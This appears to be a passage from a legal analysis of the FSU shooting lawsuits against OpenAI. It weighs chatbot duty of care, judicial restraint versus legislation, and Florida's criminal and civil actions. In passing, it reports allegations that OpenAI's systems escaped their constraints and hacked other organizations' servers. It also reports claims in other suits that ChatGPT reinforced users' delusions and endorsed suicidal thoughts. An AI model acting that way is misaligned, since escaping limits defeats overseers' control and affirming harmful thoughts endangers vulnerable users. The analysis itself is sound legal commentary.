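| No referral to a human reviewer | No, unless ChatGPT also paused the conversation | Ikner's |
| Leaving Ikner's account open | Only for Ikner, who would get no answers at all | Mainly Ikner's |

The claims about referral and suspension raise the fewest free speech problems, but they also most resemble a duty to control or report a dangerous person, which Florida's courts have been unwilling to impose. The claim about the student union is more promising on the question of duty, but it is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment defense because ChatGPT's answer was true and anyone could have published it.

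A claim based on ChatGPT's follow-up offers may be a reasonable middle course for the plaintiffs. A rule that ChatGPT must not volunteer more detail about a shooting at the user's own university would restrict very little speech, because the user could still ask for that detail. The rule would also be easy to state, unlike the one about television violence that Hoeveler rejected. But Ikner does not appear to have accepted the offers that the plaintiffs quote, so causation would still be a problem for this claim.

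## Whether courts or legislators should make the rule

OpenAI argued in November that established law recognizes no claims like these, but that does not settle whether the lawsuits should be dismissed. If no precedent covers a chatbot's part in a crime, a judge still has to choose between applying older rules and leaving the matter to lawmakers. American judges have done both with new technologies.

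### The argument for waiting

Judicial restraint is easier to defend in federal court than in state court, because a federal judge hearing a Florida claim has to predict Florida's law and has no authority to improve it. In Guarino v. Wyeth (2013), a woman who had taken a generic drug sued the makers of the brand-name version. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against her and said that federal courts should not take state tort law in new directions unless something in the state's own law supports doing so. The FSU plaintiffs are in a better position than she was, because McCain, the buried-cable case, at least supports their theory, whereas courts had repeatedly rejected hers.

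The plaintiffs also chose federal court. In Martel v. Stafford (1993), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, said that a plaintiff who does this when a state court is available can't expect the judge to make new state law. The decision doesn't bind courts in Florida, but its reasoning is a problem for the FSU plaintiffs because they could probably have kept their cases in state court by suing Ikner there together with OpenAI. A company normally can't move such a case to federal court when one of the defendants is local.

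Another reason to wait is fair notice. A statute that creates liability usually applies only to what people do after it takes effect, but a judge's ruling applies to the case at hand. If a court held in 2027 that a chatbot must consider a user's earlier messages before it answers a question about crowds, OpenAI would have to pay for breaking that rule in April 2025, before anyone had stated it. But the same objection would apply to all negligence law, which has always covered careless acts that no statute lists, including careless driving. OpenAI had also been publishing rules for its models' behavior since May 2024, so it can't easily claim it hadn't thought about the problem of dangerous answers.

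The argument from technical judgment seems better. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and how much evidence justifies reporting a user to the police. A legislature can hold hearings, set a threshold and give an agency the power to revise it. A jury sees one case, in which the warning signs turned out to be real, and the next jury may disagree with it. This is a good reason for courts not to create a duty to report users, but a weaker reason to dismiss a claim about ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, since a jury can judge one exchange without designing a monitoring system for a billion people.

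Florida's Supreme Court has deferred to legislators on a fairly similar question. In Bankston v. Brennan (1987), people injured by a drunk teenage driver sued the hosts who had served him alcohol. The court refused to recognize the claim, largely because the legislature had already passed a statute on liability for serving alcohol. No report of the FSU motions mentions a comparable statute on chatbots and violence, so OpenAI would be asking a judge to defer to lawmakers who have not yet legislated on the issue.

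### Old rules and new machines

Courts wrote much of the early law on car accidents. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Under older cases, mostly only a manufacturer's direct customers could sue it. New York's highest court let the owner sue Buick anyway, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel.

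Florida's Supreme Court went further in Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson (1920). It classified the car as a "dangerous instrumentality" and made owners liable for careless driving by anyone they allowed to use it, although no statute imposed that liability. The legislature later capped the liability of some owners, much as it restricted suits over streetlights after Clay Electric. If the FSU plaintiffs win, lawmakers would likewise be free to limit the liability. They could also create liability if the plaintiffs lose, but the victims of future shootings can't organize in advance to lobby for it because they don't know who they will be, whereas AI companies can lobby against a rule they dislike.

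The T.J. Hooper (1932) is a partial answer to the worry about technical judgment. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No statute required radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable because radios were cheap and plainly useful. By the same reasoning, a court could fault OpenAI for omitting an obvious check on dangerous answers if the plaintiffs can show that the check was practical in April 2025.

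These cases help the plaintiffs less than they might seem to, because the harm in all of them was an accident. The FSU claims are difficult mainly because Ikner allegedly chose to kill people, and courts were debating liability for other people's crimes long before chatbots existed. A judge could agree that the common law applies to new machines and still rule for OpenAI under that law.

The victims may have few other sources of compensation. They can sue Ikner, as Joshi has, but a student awaiting trial for murder is unlikely to have much money. Florida caps what a state body such as FSU can ordinarily pay at $200,000 per person. A new statute would probably not help them either, because Florida's courts presume that new liability does not apply to earlier events. Leaving the matter to lawmakers would therefore mean that Chabba's family has no claim against OpenAI. This is a strong reason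 for sympathy, but it is weaker as a legal argument because tort law has never guaranteed every victim a defendant who can pay. Meadow Pollack's parents suffered a comparable loss, and their claim against the Parkland gunman's clinic failed.

Florida's Supreme Court sometimes rewrites the law. In Hoffman v. Jones (1973), it abolished the rule that an accident victim who was even slightly careless could recover nothing, and rejected the objection that only the legislature could do this. But it also told the state's lower courts not to overrule its precedents. A federal trial judge has even less authority to do so, which makes the Eleventh Circuit's power to refer a question to Florida's Supreme Court more attractive.

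### The criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that his office would subpoena OpenAI over the FSU shooting, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The Office of Statewide Prosecution opened its criminal investigation the same month, and on 1 June the attorney general described it as ongoing. No charges have been reported since.

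That June statement doesn't specify an offense. The most likely theory is that OpenAI was a "principal" to murder. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The aiding and abetting language in the state's civil *Complaint* suggests the same theory. But a principal has to intend the crime. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, and to convict a company, prosecutors usually have to show that someone who works for it had that intent. Mall's aiding and abetting count has the same weakness, since no one has identified such an employee.

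Manslaughter by culpable negligence requires recklessness far beyond ordinary carelessness, though not an intent to kill. Prosecutors have rarely used such laws against a product's designer. In the best-known attempt, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died when their Pinto caught fire in a collision. A jury acquitted the company in 1980.

The judges in Tallahassee could infer very little from a decision not to charge OpenAI, because a company can be negligent even if its conduct is far from criminal. The investigation could matter more as a source of evidence, since prosecutors can demand internal records now, while the victims must wait for discovery. Florida's public records law generally keeps the file of an active criminal investigation confidential, but some of it may become public when the investigation ends.

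### The state's civil suit

Uthmeier's civil suit, filed on 1 June, has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). He told reporters that OpenAI and Altman could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars", according to NPR. At the maximum rate, $1 billion would require 100,000 violations. Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as a violation. The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

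The state's suit includes negligence and strict liability counts much like the victims', but its central claim is that OpenAI violated the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by deceptively marketing ChatGPT to consumers as safe and reliable. That claim doesn't require a judge to extend the law, because legislators have already prohibited deceptive marketing by any business. The victims can't sue under the act because it excludes claims for personal injury or death.

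OpenAI and Altman moved the case to federal court. They could not rely on diversity jurisdiction, because a state is not a citizen of itself, so they needed a federal question. Florida had tried to avoid one by saying in its complaint that it was suing only under state law. In September, a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back, finding that a state consumer protection claim does not belong in federal court merely because it is based on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Defendants generally can't appeal such an order, so the suit will probably stay in Highlands County. Neither side has been consistent about who should interpret Florida law, since OpenAI tried to move the state's suit out of Florida's courts while the shooting victims brought their own Florida claims in federal court.

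On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, while the case continues, stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state's grounds go well beyond violence. They include incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT, cites harm to minors* (Sutton, 2026). *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that Uthmeier also said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

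In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), listed no ruling on the request. No later outcome appears to have been reported.

The case for judicial restraint is much stronger against the injunction Uthmeier requested than against the victims' suits. A Tallahassee jury would decide whether OpenAI should pay for one past event, while a judge who granted the injunction would supervise how a San Francisco company develops its future models, without a statute defining an adequate guardrail. A Florida appeals court rejected a similar request in Penelas v. Arms Technology (2001), in which Miami-Dade County sought an order forcing gun manufacturers to change their designs. The court upheld the suit's dismissal and said that judges cannot regulate an industry under the guise of an injunction.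 Florida's legislature then barred local governments from bringing such suits, which shows that lawmakers who take up a question may side with the industry. An order restricting ChatGPT for minors would be more manageable, though it might raise free speech problems.

After Florida sued OpenAI, eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with long identical passages, and notes that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. These suits also focus on what OpenAI told the public about safety. OpenAI could cite conflicting rulings as a reason for a single national statute, but if the judges largely agree, the worry about inconsistency would look exaggerated.

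### The proposed law and what it implies

In September Uthmeier also called for a new state law. It would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on technology companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. No vote on it has been reported, and the legislature's next regular session opens in March 2027.

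OpenAI can argue from this proposal that existing law doesn't make chatbot companies pay the victims of their users' crimes, since Florida would otherwise hardly need a statute that does so. The proposed fines and monitoring support that argument less, because an ordinary negligence suit can't provide either.

But legislators often prohibit something that was already a ground for liability. Florida banned texting while driving in 2013, but a driver who hit a pedestrian while texting in 2012 could still have been negligent. A specific statute can help even people who could already sue, by making their claims quicker and more certain. Uthmeier evidently thinks current law applies to OpenAI, since he pleaded negligence and strict liability three months before he proposed the new law. In Lowry v. Parole and Probation Commission (1985), Florida's Supreme Court said that an amendment passed soon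 after a dispute over a statute's meaning can be read as explaining the original. That principle concerns statutes, so it applies only loosely to negligence, which judges developed.

The proposal is poor evidence for either side because it comes from an official who cannot pass laws, and it may never become law. If the legislature did enact it, OpenAI could base an argument on its text, particularly if it created a new right to sue or said when it took effect.

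Whether the FSU claims are old or new could still matter to future legislators. Under Kluger v. White (1973), Florida's legislature cannot abolish a long-standing right to sue unless it provides a reasonable alternative or shows an overpowering public need. If ordinary negligence law covers these claims, a later statute shielding AI companies from them would be open to challenge. If the claims are new, the legislature could probably bar them without meeting either condition.

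### Rulings in other suits

A decision in a comparable case could weaken or strengthen OpenAI's claim about established law. Judges elsewhere have issued several orders in suits linking ChatGPT to violence or suicide, but most concern procedure.

| Suit | Who was harmed | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons v. OpenAI | The user, who killed himself | Federal court, San Francisco, 13 April 2026 | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit |
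| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | Users, some of whom died by suicide | California state court, San Francisco, 3 February 2026 | Judge grouped the suits and put challenges to the complaints on hold |
| Adams estate's suit | The mother of the user in Lyons, whom he killed | California state court | No reported ruling on whether the claims are valid |
| Anonymous stalking victim's suit | The user's former girlfriend | California state court, San Francisco, April 2026 | Judge kept the user's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chats |
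| Tumbler Ridge suits | People shot by the user, and their families | Federal court, California | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss |

Suits by users' families have produced the most law so far. The best ruling for them is still Garcia, though it was against a chatbot company other than OpenAI.

Judge Seeborg denied the motion to dismiss in Lyons, as the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, reports. The result is easy to misread because he ruled only on whether the federal suit should give way to the Adams estate's case in state court, not on whether either claim is valid. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the federal suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, and the state suit is about whether it contributed to his killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams.

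Seeborg wrote in the order that questions of negligence and product liability, "especially about new technology, are frequently litigated by federal courts" and are not better left to state courts. The FSU plaintiffs can quote this against the idea that a federal judge should be cautious in chatbot cases. The remark is of limited help to them, because a judge who is willing to hear a new question of state law may still answer it cautiously.

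At least twelve lawsuits against OpenAI are now coordinated in California. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Four of the first eight suits rely on "negligence per se", in which a plaintiff uses the breach of a statute to prove carelessness, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This approach avoids the choice between judges and lawmakers, since the legislature has already said what is forbidden. But proving that a chatbot acted "deliberately" could be as hard under this statute as under Florida's law on aiding a murder.

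Fewer suits come from people whom a user harmed. The Adams suit is probably the closest to the FSU cases in its legal structure, because a ChatGPT user killed her and her estate blames the chatbot's replies. But Soelberg's lawyers quote replies that praised his delusions as divine insight, while none of the replies to Ikner quoted so far encourages him in that way.

In the stalking case, OpenAI had already suspended the man's account on 8 April, the day it says it first learned of the situation. The judge told it to keep the account blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court can far more easily order a company to block one named user at a known victim's request than to detect an unknown gunman, and the ruling doesn't cover damages.

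The Tumbler Ridge suits may not produce a ruling on duty soon either, because OpenAI argues that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A judge who agreed would not need to decide what the company owed the victims. The latest step came in December, when a judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

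No reported decision has settled whether OpenAI can be liable to someone whom a ChatGPT user attacked, and the judges in Tallahassee may be the first to rule on it. Victories for users' families in other cases would help the FSU plaintiffs on some points, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. They would help much less in showing that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, because a company has a closer relationship with its own customer than with strangers in a student union.
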